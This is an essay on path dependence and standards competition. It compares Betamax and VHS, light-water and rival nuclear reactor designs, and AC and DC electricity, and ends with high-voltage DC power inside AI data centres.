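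Betamax and VHS recorders both write the picture in narrow diagonal tracks across the moving tape. If the tape runs at half speed, a cassette lasts twice as long, but each track has half the space and the picture gets worse. Sony halved the speed to get from one hour to two, and Matsushita did the same to get from two to four. JVC's staff thought the four-hour version a "bastardization" of VHS and would not help with it. JVC did not sell such a machine under its own name until 1979.

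Which format had the better picture depends on the length of the recording. Beta could show about 250 lines of detail at its original one-hour speed, and VHS could show about 240. But someone recording a two-hour film in 1977 had to use the slower speed on a Betamax, while a VHS owner could use VHS's faster speed.

### Why VHS pulled ahead

Arthur attributed VHS's victory to film rental. Shops stocked more titles in the format that more people owned, and new buyers then chose the format with more films to rent. Cusumano and colleagues agree that this happened, but it happened too late to give VHS its lead. VHS had already passed Beta in 1978. In the late 1970s three-quarters of American VCR owners had bought no recorded tapes, and as late as 1983, 40 percent never used them. Sales and rentals of recorded tapes doubled every year from 1982 to 1986.

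Rental is a much better explanation for Beta's later decline. After years of growth, Beta production fell by 44 percent in 1985 and by another 67 percent in 1986. Cusumano and colleagues think that Beta might otherwise have survived as a second format, perhaps for people who mainly recorded broadcasts or made home movies.

The prospect of rental may have mattered before rental itself did. Richard Rosenbloom, one of Cusumano's co-authors, told Puffert that companies expected a single format to dominate largely because they foresaw a market for recorded films. RCA, at least, was thinking about that market, and gave away two recorded cassettes with each machine in 1978. But many others were not. Forecasters in 1980 and 1981 typically expected recorders to reach no more than 15 to 30 percent of homes, and at least one leading American company decided in 1982 that customers would not accept rental.

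Beta's head start is also a problem for any account in which buyers simply follow the majority. Arthur wrote that the formats appeared at about the same time and began with roughly equal shares, but Beta went on sale in Japan eighteen months before VHS. By the end of 1977, manufacturers had made 619,000 Beta recorders and 449,000 VHS recorders. If buyers had mainly wanted the format with more users, Beta should have pulled further ahead.

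Liebowitz and Margolis think playing time outweighed this head start, and the dates support them. Beta's share fell by 15 percentage points in 1978, when VHS could record for four hours and Beta for only two or three. It fell by less than 2 points in 1979, when Sony reached 4.5 hours and had the longer recording time for five months. It fell by 5 points in 1980, after VHS had reached six hours. But Beta did not regain any share even in 1979, so by then something else was probably helping VHS keep its lead.

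They also stress that VHS won in Europe and Japan as well as in the United States, which suggests that buyers everywhere preferred it, but the three markets were not really independent tests. Japanese companies made the machines for all three and exported about 80 percent of their output from 1979. JVC also recruited most of the European brands that had not committed to a rival Philips format, so many European shoppers would have found more VHS machines than Beta ones, whatever they thought about playing time.

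Recruitment of this kind is central to Cusumano and colleagues' explanation. Sony would not build recorders for other companies to sell under their own names, and in July 1975 it refused Hitachi a licence. JVC supplied machines to Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi and let its partners help improve the format. But according to a teaching case from New York University's Stern School of Business, JVC shared VHS so openly that it earned little from its investment.

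The alliances gave VHS more shops and better-known brands. In 1976 the companies that came to support VHS sold nearly 60 percent of the colour televisions in Japan, and Beta's supporters sold 37 percent. In the United States the figures were 49 and 41 percent. If every company had sold recorders in proportion to its televisions, VHS would have taken about 62 percent of the two formats' sales in Japan and 54 percent in the United States. VHS had 60 percent of world production in 1978, so the alliances could explain much of its early lead. They do not explain all of it in the United States, where VHS was outselling Beta by more than two to one by the middle of 1979.

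Cusumano and colleagues also attribute a large part of VHS's advantage to manufacturing capacity. In 1978 Matsushita alone could make 100,000 recorders a month, while all the Beta companies together could make 65,000. But at that rate the Beta companies could have made 780,000 machines that year, and they made 594,000, so a shortage of machines is unlikely to be the main reason Beta fell behind in 1978. Matsushita's size probably mattered more in other ways. RCA had turned JVC down as a supplier because JVC was too small, and RCA paid Matsushita $100 less for each recorder than its main American competitor, Zenith, paid Sony.

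After RCA chose VHS, the American brands General Electric, Magnavox, Sylvania and Curtis Mathes followed in 1977, reasoning that RCA's format would probably dominate the American market. This process was self-reinforcing, as in Arthur's model, but it took place among a few companies instead of thousands of buyers. It also depended on how many recorders the companies expected RCA to sell, so Sony's existing sales gave Beta little protection.

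RCA's decision connects most of these explanations. RCA rejected the Betamax because it wanted longer tapes, which Matsushita could supply in the quantities RCA needed. RCA's choice led other brands to adopt VHS, and a few years later the rental shops drove Beta out of the market. Puffert argues that deliberate strategy and path dependence worked together here, which is more convincing than Liebowitz and Margolis's tendency to treat them as opposites. The companies fought for an early lead partly because they expected it to grow, and a good strategy then had effects that lasted long after Sony had matched the original four-hour tape. We cannot say how much each cause contributed, because the four-hour machine, the lower price and RCA's shops all arrived in America in the same few months.

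### Whether another outcome was possible, and whether it would have been better

The outcome seems to have been open until at least 1976. If Sony had accepted Hitachi in 1975, it would have gained a large ally, and Hitachi would not have helped JVC recruit Sharp and Mitsubishi. Sony's impatience with partners came partly from its disappointment over the U-Matic, which ended up mostly in schools and other institutions. This is a good example of an early event with an unrelated cause. The playing time of home recorders was less open. RCA's test had already suggested that customers would insist on at least two hours, so Sony probably could not have won with a one-hour tape.

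There is little evidence that Beta was better for home users. Liebowitz and Margolis cite Bruce Klopfenstein's 1989 review of four comparisons in *Consumer Reports*. VHS had the better picture in two, Beta had it in one, and there was no difference in the fourth. Sony was often first with new features, such as wireless remote control and high-fidelity sound, but JVC or Matsushita usually matched them within months. Beta's smaller cassette was an advantage for anyone who cared about size. For most people who wanted to record a film or a match in 1977 or 1978, VHS was probably the better format.

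It is less clear whether VHS stayed better. Puffert describes the Betamax's inability to record a football game as a temporary problem that may have had permanent effects. In *Re-Thinking the Network Economy* (2002), Liebowitz replied that VHS's larger cassette was a permanent advantage, because a cassette with more tape can run it faster for the same playing time and so record a better picture. The reasoning is sound, but the mixed results in *Consumer Reports* suggest that the difference was too small to show up consistently. By the early 1980s Beta could record for five hours, and Liebowitz and Margolis themselves wrote that staying with it might have done the market no great harm.

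Sony could have acted differently with what it knew at the time. Seven months before the Betamax went on sale, RCA had told the company that longer tapes were needed. Sony's Akio Morita later called it a mistake not to have worked harder to bring other companies into a "family" behind the format. The mistake was expensive for Sony, which began making VHS recorders itself in 1988, but that doesn't mean the public was worse off.

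The public's clearer loss came from having two formats at all. By the end of 1988 manufacturers had made 26 million Beta recorders, and their owners had a shrinking choice of films to rent. An agreement in 1976 would have prevented this. The makers of compact discs and DVDs later agreed on common standards in advance. But the ministry first proposed in 1976 that everyone adopt the Betamax, and without a rival Sony would have had less reason to lengthen its tapes or cut its prices. Buyers might have avoided owning an obsolete machine but waited longer for one that could record a whole football game.

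## Whether light-water reactors won on merit

Sony and JVC competed for buyers who could compare their machines in a shop. By contrast, navies and governments made most of the early choices about nuclear reactors, starting before any reactor had supplied a town with electricity. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water, went on to win almost everywhere. They make up 354 of the 425 units in the performance figures of *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

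Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light-water reactors won largely because the US Navy had developed them for submarines, and that they were probably not the best type for generating electricity. If he is right, this is the most expensive known case of lock-in to a worse variant.

### Coolant, moderator and fuel

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and a fluid called the coolant carries this heat out of the core. Each split also releases fast neutrons. Slow neutrons are much better at splitting further uranium-235 atoms, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them.

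A light-water reactor uses ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow neutrons. Water slows neutrons within a short distance, which allows a small core, but it also absorbs some of them. Natural uranium, which is only 0.7 percent uranium-235, cannot keep a chain reaction going under these conditions, so the fuel has to be enriched. In a pressurised-water reactor, the water in the core stays liquid and its heat boils a separate supply of water, while in a boiling-water reactor the water turns to steam in the core itself.

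Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and absorbs far fewer neutrons. A heavy-water reactor can therefore run on natural uranium, although the heavy water itself is expensive. Canada's version, the Candu, holds its fuel in hundreds of pressure tubes that pass through a tank of heavy water, and operators can refuel one tube while the rest keep running. Graphite also absorbs few neutrons but needs a lot of room to slow them, so gas-graphite reactors have very large cores. These are typical figures:

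| Type | Coolant | Moderator | Uranium-235 in the fuel | Heat per cubic metre of core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | 3–5% | 100 MW |
| Boiling water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | 3–5% | 50 MW |
| Candu | Heavy water | Heavy water | 0.7% | 12 MW |
| British advanced gas-cooled | Carbon dioxide | Graphite | 2–3% | 3 MW |
| Modern high-temperature gas-cooled | Helium | Graphite | 8–16% | 3–5 MW |

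The last column matters most when a reactor loses its coolant. Fragments of split atoms keep decaying after the chain reaction stops, at first giving off about 6 percent of full power, or nearly 200 megawatts in a large reactor. *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (Rofer, 2015) explains that when a pipe breaks in a light-water reactor, the loss of the moderator ends the chain reaction, but the remaining heat might still melt the core. The core is so compact that emergency water has to arrive quickly.

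A Candu that loses coolant keeps most of its moderator, and the chain reaction at first speeds up slightly, so the reactor needs fast shutdown systems. But the surrounding tank of cool heavy water can absorb some of the heat. In a gas-graphite reactor, hundreds of tonnes of graphite warm up slowly and give operators more time, but air or steam may get in and react with the hot graphite.

### From a submarine to the power station

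The price of electricity played no part in the Navy's choices of reactor for its submarines. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, had to choose a type around 1950. Gas cooling would have taken up too much space. A water-cooled reactor was compact, naval engineers were familiar with water, and Rofer adds that the water shielded the crew from radiation. The Navy also tried liquid sodium in its second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, but replaced that reactor with a pressurised-water one after a few years.

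Cowan traces the move of light-water reactors from naval vessels to civilian power stations to the Soviet atomic bomb test of August 1949. The test made the American government eager to show that it led in civilian nuclear power, and to attract other countries to American technology before they turned to the Soviet Union. Speed therefore mattered more than finding the best design. After Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, the quickest course was to adapt the reactor that Rickover's team was designing for an aircraft carrier. The adapted reactor was built at the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania, which started up in 1957.

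Britain and France had begun with gas-graphite reactors, which suited countries that had little enriched uranium and wanted plutonium for weapons. In 1958 the United States signed an agreement with Euratom, the nuclear organisation of the European Community's six member countries. The agreement offered cheap loans and guaranteed supplies of enriched fuel to European utilities that bought American types of reactor. Only three plants were built under it, but Italian, German, French and Belgian engineers gained experience with light-water reactors from them.

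In the United States, General Electric and Westinghouse began selling complete plants at a fixed price in 1963, and they lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Utilities ordered 13 reactors from 1962 to 1965, then about 50 in the next two years. Subsidising early buyers in this way fits Liebowitz and Margolis's account, but the subsidy went to the design that was ready for sale, and no rival was developed enough to compete with it.

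Other countries then switched to light-water reactors one at a time. Charles de Gaulle had supported French gas-graphite reactors as a mark of independence, while the state electricity company wanted light water because it looked cheaper. De Gaulle resigned in April 1969, and the next government adopted light water that November. Britain did not switch until the late 1970s. Canada opened its first full-sized Candu station, at Pickering in Ontario, in 1971, after most large buyers had committed to a design.

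Rickover's choice fits David's meaning of "accident", because its causes had nothing to do with what was later at stake. But a different choice might not have changed the outcome. The United States had built enormous enrichment plants for its bombs, which removed light water's main disadvantage whatever the Navy did. The Soviet Union began with both graphite and pressurised-water reactors, and Russia now builds mainly pressurised-water ones. This suggests that light water could have done well without Rickover, although the Soviet case isn't an independent test, since Soviet submarines also ran on pressurised water and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 discredited the Soviet graphite design.

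### How much a head start was worth

Cowan cites evidence that the capital cost of a plant fell by about 10 percent each time a firm doubled the number it had built. (Other influences, including stricter safety rules and longer delays, raised American costs over the same years.) If a firm's first light-water plant costs 100, its sixteenth, after four doublings, costs about 66. A newcomer whose design is inherently a quarter cheaper would have to charge 75 for its first plant, and would lose the order.

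But the newcomer's second plant would cost 67.5 and its third about 63. Only the first two plants would need subsidies, totalling about 11, or a sixth of the price of one plant. So learning at this rate cannot by itself lock out a design that everyone knows to be 25 percent cheaper.

Light water's lead was harder to overcome than that for two reasons. First, the first few plants would not have shown whether the newcomer was cheaper, because a reactor's running costs take decades to emerge. This is the bandit problem that Cowan had modelled, with each trial costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Second, much of the learning took place outside the firms that built reactors. Regulators, fuel manufacturers, universities and operators had adapted to light water, so a newcomer would have had to pay for part of their retraining too.

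### Whether heavy water was better

Cowan's evidence that light water was inferior came mainly from Canada. A reactor's load factor is the electricity it produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Up to 1987, light-water reactors had averaged 63 percent and heavy-water reactors 73 percent. If two plants had the same capacity and cost the same to build, that difference would make the heavy-water plant's capital cost per unit of electricity about 14 percent lower, and construction accounts for most of a nuclear plant's cost. Cowan also cited a comparison in which power from a Candu, the Canadian heavy-water reactor, cost about 75 percent as much as power from a comparable American plant.

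Both figures depend on who built and ran the reactors as well as on their design. One public utility, Ontario Hydro, built most of the Candus in series and could borrow cheaply, whereas dozens of American utilities bought plants of many different designs. Canada's advantage also faded after Cowan wrote. Ontario Hydro finished its Darlington station in 1993, far over budget, and in 1997 it decided to take seven older reactors out of service because of years of poor maintenance and management.

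Load factors have since changed places. The IAEA gives these figures for 2022 to 2024, in which the forced loss rate measures output lost to unexpected faults:

| Type | Load factor | Planned losses | Forced loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water | 81.0% | 12.3% | 3.3% |
| Boiling water | 91.4% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Heavy water | 74.1% | 21.5% | 3.1% |
| Gas-cooled | 71.3% | 16.8% | 8.7% |

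The average load factor of heavy-water reactors has hardly changed from Cowan's 73 percent, while that of light-water reactors has risen from 63 percent to more than 80. World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) finds that average load factors for all reactors have risen in every decade since the 1970s, most of all in the 1980s and 1990s. American reactors averaged less than 60 percent in the early 1980s and have averaged about 90 percent since the early 2000s. Many are the same reactors, which operators now refuel less often and return to service sooner, so the earlier figure of 63 percent was not a limit of the design.

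The new figures don't show that heavy-water reactors are unreliable, either. Their forced loss rate is slightly lower than that of pressurised-water reactors, and the gap in load factor comes from planned stoppages. These take 26 percent of possible output from heavy-water reactors of 600 megawatts or more, but only 13.5 percent from smaller ones. Canadian operators have been taking large Candus offline for years at a time to replace their pressure tubes and other worn parts. The need for this work is a drawback of the design, but the work is spread unevenly over a reactor's life, and much of it happened to fall in these three years. The smaller heavy-water reactors, many of them in India, had a load factor of 81.5 percent, about the same as pressurised-water reactors.

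Increasing returns would also explain light water's improvement. Operators of several hundred similar reactors can learn from one another's mistakes, and there were never that many heavy-water reactors. Cowan acknowledged that nobody can prove light water inferior, because nobody knows how good the other types would have become with as much development. The same uncertainty makes it hard to prove that light water was better. Heavy water looked better on the evidence available in 1987, but later evidence suggests the two types are close enough that light water's greater experience could account for the difference.

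### Britain's experience with gas

Britain is the best test of what happens when a country stays with a reactor type other than light water. In 1965 its government chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor over American light-water designs for its second round of nuclear stations. The carbon dioxide that cools these reactors can leave the core much hotter than water can, so they turn more of their heat into electricity. Construction went badly, and Dungeness B, the first station ordered, supplied no power until 1983.

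The British programme's problems are not clear evidence against gas cooling, because three industrial groups built the early stations to three different designs and so lost much of the learning that a single design would have brought. Britain finished only 14 of the reactors in all. The gas-cooled units in the IAEA's figures are what remained of that programme. Their forced loss rate is the highest of the four types, but they were old, and three of the eleven closed in 2022. World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report 2025* (2025) lists nine operable reactors in Britain. Eight are advanced gas-cooled, and the other is the pressurised-water reactor at Sizewell, which resulted from the change of policy in the late 1970s.

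Britain's experience shows that a country that avoids the dominant variant has to find and fix every fault by itself, which is a disadvantage even with good engineers and a ten-year head start. A country with a larger programme and one standard design might still have done better with gas-cooled reactors.

Supporters of other reactors usually stress safety more than cost. The physicist Edwin Lyman examined their claims for the Union of Concerned Scientists in *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* (2021) and concluded that sodium-cooled, gas-cooled and molten-salt designs are no better overall than light water, and in some respects worse. Sodium burns in contact with air or water, for instance, and the safety of a gas-cooled design depends on factories making billions of tiny fuel particles with very few defects. The Union has criticised the safety of light-water plants for half a century, so this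 conclusion is unlikely to reflect loyalty to the established technology.

Lyman compared designs as they stood in 2021, when light-water reactors had been tested and repaired far more than the alternatives. His findings are a good reason not to expect that switching now would easily improve safety. They are much weaker evidence about 1955, when light water's own faults were still unknown and each type had decades of possible improvement ahead.

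### The dispute over molten salt

The molten-salt reactor has the most passionate supporters of any reactor design that was passed over. Its fuel is dissolved in a hot liquid salt that also carries the heat away. The salt stays liquid at ordinary pressure, so no high-pressure steam can burst a pipe, and in an emergency the salt can drain into a tank where the chain reaction stops. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a small one, the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment, from 1965 to 1969.

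Many supporters believe the government dropped a better reactor for political reasons. Rofer, who worked in Los Alamos's reactor division when the government closed it, partly supports this view. Milton Shaw had worked under Rickover and from 1964 directed reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. From about 1968 he concentrated its resources on the fast breeder, a sodium-cooled reactor that makes more plutonium fuel than it burns. He seems not to have seriously consulted the laboratories' senior staff. Alvin Weinberg, the head of Oak Ridge, was reportedly livid. Albert Crewe, who ran Argonne National Laboratory, had already objected that the laboratory's purpose was "not to build submarines but to produce knowledge".

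This decision came too late to explain light water's victory, since American utilities had already ordered more than 60 reactors by 1968, nearly all of them light-water. Shaw was also trying to replace light water, because experts expected uranium to run short. Oak Ridge kept some molten-salt work going until the mid-1970s. The United States made its weapons plutonium in separate military reactors, which weakens another popular story, that officials rejected molten salt because it was no use for making bombs.

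The experiment had also not shown that molten salt would work in a power station. In about four years it ran for the equivalent of 13,000 hours at full power, a load factor of less than 40 percent, although researchers shut it down on purpose for some of that time. It generated no electricity, and engineers later found that the salt had caused shallow cracks in the metal that contained it. Rofer regrets the loss of the alternatives but calls the experiments of the 1960s "barely proof of concept".

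Rofer's most serious criticism of Shaw is that he also cut research into loss-of-coolant accidents in light-water reactors, because he believed that the problem was under control or that industry could handle it. The meltdowns at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 were both accidents of this kind, and she thinks continued research might have produced the necessary changes in time. If so, some of the harm that people blame on the choice of light water came from the later neglect of safety research.

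Molten salt reactors could have turned out better than light-water reactors, but the government stopped developing them before anyone could find out. It's fair to criticize the government for this, but it isn't evidence that molten salt reactors were better.

### What the new reactors could show

Some of these paths are open again. Patel (2026) reports in *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase* that on 9 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its first construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly six decades. NRC (2026) counts it as the year's third permit for an advanced reactor.

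The first of the three went to TerraPower for a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. In its March announcement, NRC (2026) called this its first approval of a reactor not based on light water in more than 40 years. Construction began in April, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). The plant will store heat in molten salt, but it is not a molten-salt reactor.

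The second "advanced" reactor is a light-water one. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) describes a 300-megawatt boiling-water reactor that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, may build at Clinch River. The company has not announced a construction date and is still negotiating over who will share the cost. Shaw's programme had planned to build its prototype breeder on the same site.

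The permit for gas-cooled reactors covers four 80-megawatt units, designed by X-energy, at a Dow chemical works in Texas. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow has not decided whether to build them. The company expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and the plant could start up in the early 2030s if it also obtains an operating licence.

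China is further ahead. Its gas-cooled plant at Shidao Bay, where two small reactors drive one turbine, entered commercial operation in December 2023. Earlier that year, its operators cut off the active cooling to each reactor in turn, and both cooled down without emergency systems. World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* lists 6 November 2026 as the construction start date for a 600-megawatt successor at Xuwei. China also has a very small experimental molten-salt reactor in the Gobi Desert, which first sustained a chain reaction in 2023.

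These projects can test claims that have rested on calculation. X-energy expects its fuel to justify an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, compared with 10 miles for conventional light-water plants. The Shidao Bay tests make the physics behind this more credible. But part of the difference comes from the reactors' small size, and small light-water reactors may also qualify for smaller zones. If Dow builds all four units, their costs will also give some idea of how fast gas-cooled reactors become cheaper to build. At Cowan's rate of 10 percent per doubling, the fourth should cost about 19 percent less than the first.

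Even a great success for the new designs would not show that utilities should have bought gas-cooled reactors in 1965, because these designs depend on fuel manufacturing and computer modelling that nobody had then. A failure would be hard to interpret too, because a first attempt would be competing with a technology that accounts for most of the world's 20,000 reactor-years of experience. New light-water plants can also run far over budget. The two reactors that Georgia Power completed at Vogtle in 2023 and 2024 cost more than twice the original estimate.

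The fairest comparison would be between the plants planned for Texas, Wyoming and Clinch River, if all three go ahead, because each would be an early unit under the same regulator in roughly the same years. Even then, one plant of each kind would be too few to tell whether differences in results came from the design or from the competence of the builders.

None of the three American permits is for a heavy-water reactor, the rival to light water for which Cowan had the best evidence. India is still developing heavy-water reactors, and according to the IAEA, a 630-megawatt one based on Candu designs began commercial operation there in March 2024. Canada, which invented the Candu, is now building the first of four light-water BWRX-300s next to the Candus at Darlington, Ontario. The Tennessee Valley Authority has chosen the same model, and projects in Texas, Poland and Britain also plan to use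 it. By choosing light water for its new reactors, Ontario can expect to share suppliers and operating experience with these other projects.

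## Alternating current's victory and the return of direct current

Gas-cooled reactors, which lost to light-water reactors, are only now being reconsidered, but direct current (DC) has already returned to use. DC flows one way around a circuit, while alternating current (AC) reverses direction many times a second. AC displaced DC from most electricity supply during the twentieth century, but the longest power lines in the world now use DC, and some data centres have begun to adopt it.

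### Why voltage decides how far power can travel

Electric power is voltage multiplied by current, and a wire loses power as heat in proportion to the square of the current. Suppose a station sends 11 kilowatts at 110 volts along a line with a resistance of 0.1 ohms. The current is 100 amperes, and the line loses 100² × 0.1 = 1,000 watts, or 9 percent of the power. At 1,100 volts, the same power needs only 10 amperes, and the loss is 10² × 0.1 = 10 watts. Raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the loss to a hundredth, or allows an engineer to accept the original loss and use a hundredth of the copper.

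Lamps in homes still needed a low voltage, so the benefit depended on changing the voltage along the way. A transformer does this with two coils of wire. A changing current in one coil induces a current in the other, and the ratio of turns in the coils sets the ratio of voltages. A steady direct current induces nothing, so a transformer cannot change its voltage. In the 1880s the usual way to change DC voltage was to have a motor drive a separate generator, which was expensive and wasted power.

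### Edison against Westinghouse

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, supplying DC at 110 volts. The cost of copper kept such a station from supplying customers more than about a mile away, according to *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems and the Persistence of Direct Current* (Millard, 1992). Edison's later three-wire system extended the limit to at most about six miles. George Westinghouse's company installed its first AC lighting system in Buffalo in 1886, and Thomson-Houston, a Massachusetts maker of street lighting, also began selling AC equipment.

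A French syndicate then cornered the copper market, and the price rose from 10 cents a pound in 1886 to 20 cents in 1888. An unrelated event like this could tip a close contest, but AC continued to gain after the syndicate collapsed in 1889.

Edison's side ran a publicity campaign in which it electrocuted animals to show that AC was dangerous, but this does not seem to have discouraged buyers much. AVEVA's *A.C. v.s. D.C* quotes a book reporting that Westinghouse received orders for 45,000 lights in October 1888 alone, during the campaign. Fear of high voltages had more effect by leading to strict regulation, which Millard finds slowed AC in North America and halted it in Britain. Accidents with high-voltage street lamps would have caused some of that fear even without Edison's campaign.

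In 1892 Edison's company merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric, which soon made AC equipment as well. The planners of the Niagara Falls power station chose AC, and according to Physics World, the battle was over by the time the station opened in 1895.

Customers had good reasons to keep using DC after that date. Early AC had no practical motor. The induction motor, which arrived in the 1890s, was hard to start under load, while DC motors pulled strongly from a standstill and gave good speed control. Trams and lifts needed both, and the electrical industry made its profits from trams in that decade. Even Niagara's two largest customers converted its AC to DC. One ran trams at 600 volts, and the other supplied Buffalo with 220 volts for lighting and 550 for motors.

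### The machine that joined the two systems

The rotary converter, a single spinning machine that takes in AC at one end and delivers DC at the other, made this possible. In *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, the French version of a 1988 article, David and Bunn (1991) call a device that joins incompatible systems a "gateway technology". They argue that the rotary converter helped AC expand and displace DC in the United States between 1890 and 1910. A city could buy cheap AC power from a large distant station, turn its old DC stations into substations, and keep its cables and motors.

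Suppose, using invented figures, that replacing a city's DC system with AC would cost 100, and that cheaper power from a distant station is worth 60 over the system's remaining life. The city would lose 40 by switching, so it would stay with DC. If converters cost 20 and let the city keep most of its equipment, it would gain 40 by connecting to the AC network and would no longer be locked in.

But the same city would eventually have moved to AC without the converter. Once the old equipment wore out, the city would have had to pay for a new system either way. American electricity output also roughly quadrupled between 1902 and 1912, so equipment from before 1902 soon made up a small part of the total. And a town choosing its first system had little reason to copy a distant city's DC, because its lamps and motors had to match only its own supply. The network effect was therefore much weaker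 than for railway gauge.

Cities could also have connected their AC and DC systems without the rotary converter, by using an AC motor to turn a DC generator. If each machine were 90 percent efficient, the pair would deliver 81 percent of the power, a poor but usable share. The rotary converter therefore probably made AC's victory earlier and cheaper but did not decide it. The lower cost still mattered, because a slower transition would have given DC companies more time to seek legal limits on voltage, as Edison's side did in the United States.

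The Roots of Progress' *Why AC won the Electricity Wars* goes further and argues that physics and economics doomed DC from the start. That is mostly right for long-distance transmission with the equipment of the time. The Swiss engineer René Thury found a way to send DC at high voltage by connecting generators in series so that their voltages added up. One of his lines carried hydroelectric power about 200 kilometres to Lyon from 1906 to 1936. But his system needed a great deal of rotating machinery at both ends, and few companies copied it. We have better evidence about how this alternative performed than we have for most defeated variants, because engineers built it and ran it for thirty years.

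Physics explains less of what happened inside cities. Mixed systems, which transmitted AC but supplied DC to many customers, were the dominant form of supply in the early twentieth century. In London, Sebastian Ferranti designed a station at Deptford in 1888 to send out AC at 10,000 volts and light a million lamps, but local authorities kept their own small systems, which left him without the market he needed. The rotary converter may have prolonged the use of DC by making it cheap to keep. New York's electricity company did not cut off its last DC customer until 2007.

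Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, show in a theoretical model that converters can make an outcome worse, partly because someone who can buy a converter has less incentive to adopt what everyone else uses. Japan may be an example. In the 1890s, the east bought German generators and the west bought American ones, so the east has since used AC at 50 cycles a second and the west at 60. Converter stations join the two halves, which has made the split easier to live with. But when the 2011 earthquake shut down power stations in the east, those converters could bring only about one gigawatt from the west.

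Farrell and Saloner also find that a company with sole control of one technology may want to make conversion costly. General Electric had little reason to do so after 1892, since it sold both kinds of equipment.

### How direct current came back

Engineers needed a cheap way to raise DC to a high voltage and lower it again. They solved this by using AC transformers at both ends of a line and converting to DC only for the journey between them. The mercury-arc valve made this practical. It lets current pass in only one direction, and engineers can control when it starts to conduct. A group of valves can produce DC by switching between AC's alternating pulses, and another group at the far end can convert the DC back to AC.

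In 1954 the Swedish company ASEA used mercury valves in the first commercial high-voltage DC link, which sent 20 megawatts to the island of Gotland through about 100 kilometres of undersea cable. Semiconductor switches began to replace these valves in the 1970s, and transistors that can turn current off as well as on came into use in the late 1990s.

A DC line costs less per kilometre because each wire carries more power. The insulation on an AC line has to withstand the peak voltage of each cycle, which is about 1.414 times the effective voltage. A DC line can run at that peak voltage continuously. With the same insulation and current, two DC wires carry 2 × 1.414 ≈ 2.83 units of power and three AC wires carry 3. The DC line therefore delivers 94 percent as much power with two-thirds of the wire, and its towers can be smaller.

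However, the converter stations are expensive. If they add $300 million to a project and DC saves $500,000 on each kilometre of line, DC becomes cheaper beyond 600 kilometres. Actual costs vary considerably, but engineers usually put the break-even distance for overhead lines at roughly 600 to 800 kilometres.

Under the sea it is more like 50 kilometres. A cable's conductor and its metal sheath lie close together with insulation between them, so the cable stores electric charge. DC charges the cable once, when an operator switches it on. AC has to charge and discharge it in every cycle, and the current that does this takes up room in the conductor. Suppose a cable can carry 1,000 amperes and needs 8 amperes of charging current for each kilometre, a realistic figure at 220,000 volts. Charging current is a quarter of a cycle out of step with useful current, so the two combine like the short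 sides of a right-angled triangle. If all the charging current comes from one end, this is what remains:

| Length of cable | Charging current | Useful current left |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 200 A | 98% |
| 50 km | 400 A | 92% |
| 75 km | 600 A | 80% |
| 100 km | 800 A | 60% |
| 125 km | 1,000 A | 0% |

Engineers can extend the range of AC cables with compensating equipment and by feeding the charging current from both ends, but this adds cost. Distant offshore wind farms therefore often use DC. In 2013, GE won the contract to build the converters for DolWin3, a German offshore link with more than 100 miles of cable under sea and land. In China, Asia's first offshore wind project to use DC transmission passed 10 billion kilowatt-hours of delivered electricity in August 2026, according to China Daily's *Offshore wind power hits DC transmission milestone* (2026).

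China also has the longest and most powerful overhead DC line, which opened in 2019 and can carry 12 gigawatts about 3,300 kilometres from Xinjiang to Anhui at 1.1 million volts. Others have followed at 800,000 volts. The line from Hami to Chongqing had delivered more than 30 billion kilowatt-hours by July 2026 (People's Daily Online, *Chongqing end of Hami-Chongqing ±800 kV UHV DC power transmission project*, 2026). Builders finished the Gansu section of another line, from Gansu to Zhejiang, in September (CGTN, *China's Gansu-Zhejiang UHV project reaches key milestone*, 2026).

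The newest line runs more than 1,000 kilometres from northern Shaanxi to Anhui. Dai (2026), in *延安送电大别山 西电东送再添战略大动脉*, reports that it began operating on 30 June with a capacity of 8 gigawatts and should deliver over 36 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That is about half of what it could carry running constantly at full power. In Anhui, the power enters an ordinary AC network.

AC is also still used at very high voltages. Dai counts 22 AC and 21 DC projects in the ultra-high-voltage network of State Grid, the company that runs most of China's grid. The AC lines form regional backbones. AC suits this use because a line can connect to a town along its route through a transformer, whereas each extra connection to a DC line needs another converter station.

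### Direct current inside AI data centres

Computer chips run on DC, so data centres have to convert the AC that arrives from the grid. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells them in racks (cabinets of linked computers) that have been using more and more power. In 2025 it said that distributing power inside a rack at 54 volts would not suit racks that use a megawatt, and that it planned to move to 800 volts DC from 2027.

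Low voltage requires high current, which wastes power in the conductors, and the same problem limited Edison's stations. Delivering a megawatt takes about 18,500 amperes at 54 volts but 1,250 at 800 volts. For the same conductor, the loss at 800 volts would be about 220 times lower. Because the 54-volt supply is also DC, this part of the improvement comes from the higher voltage rather than from direct current.

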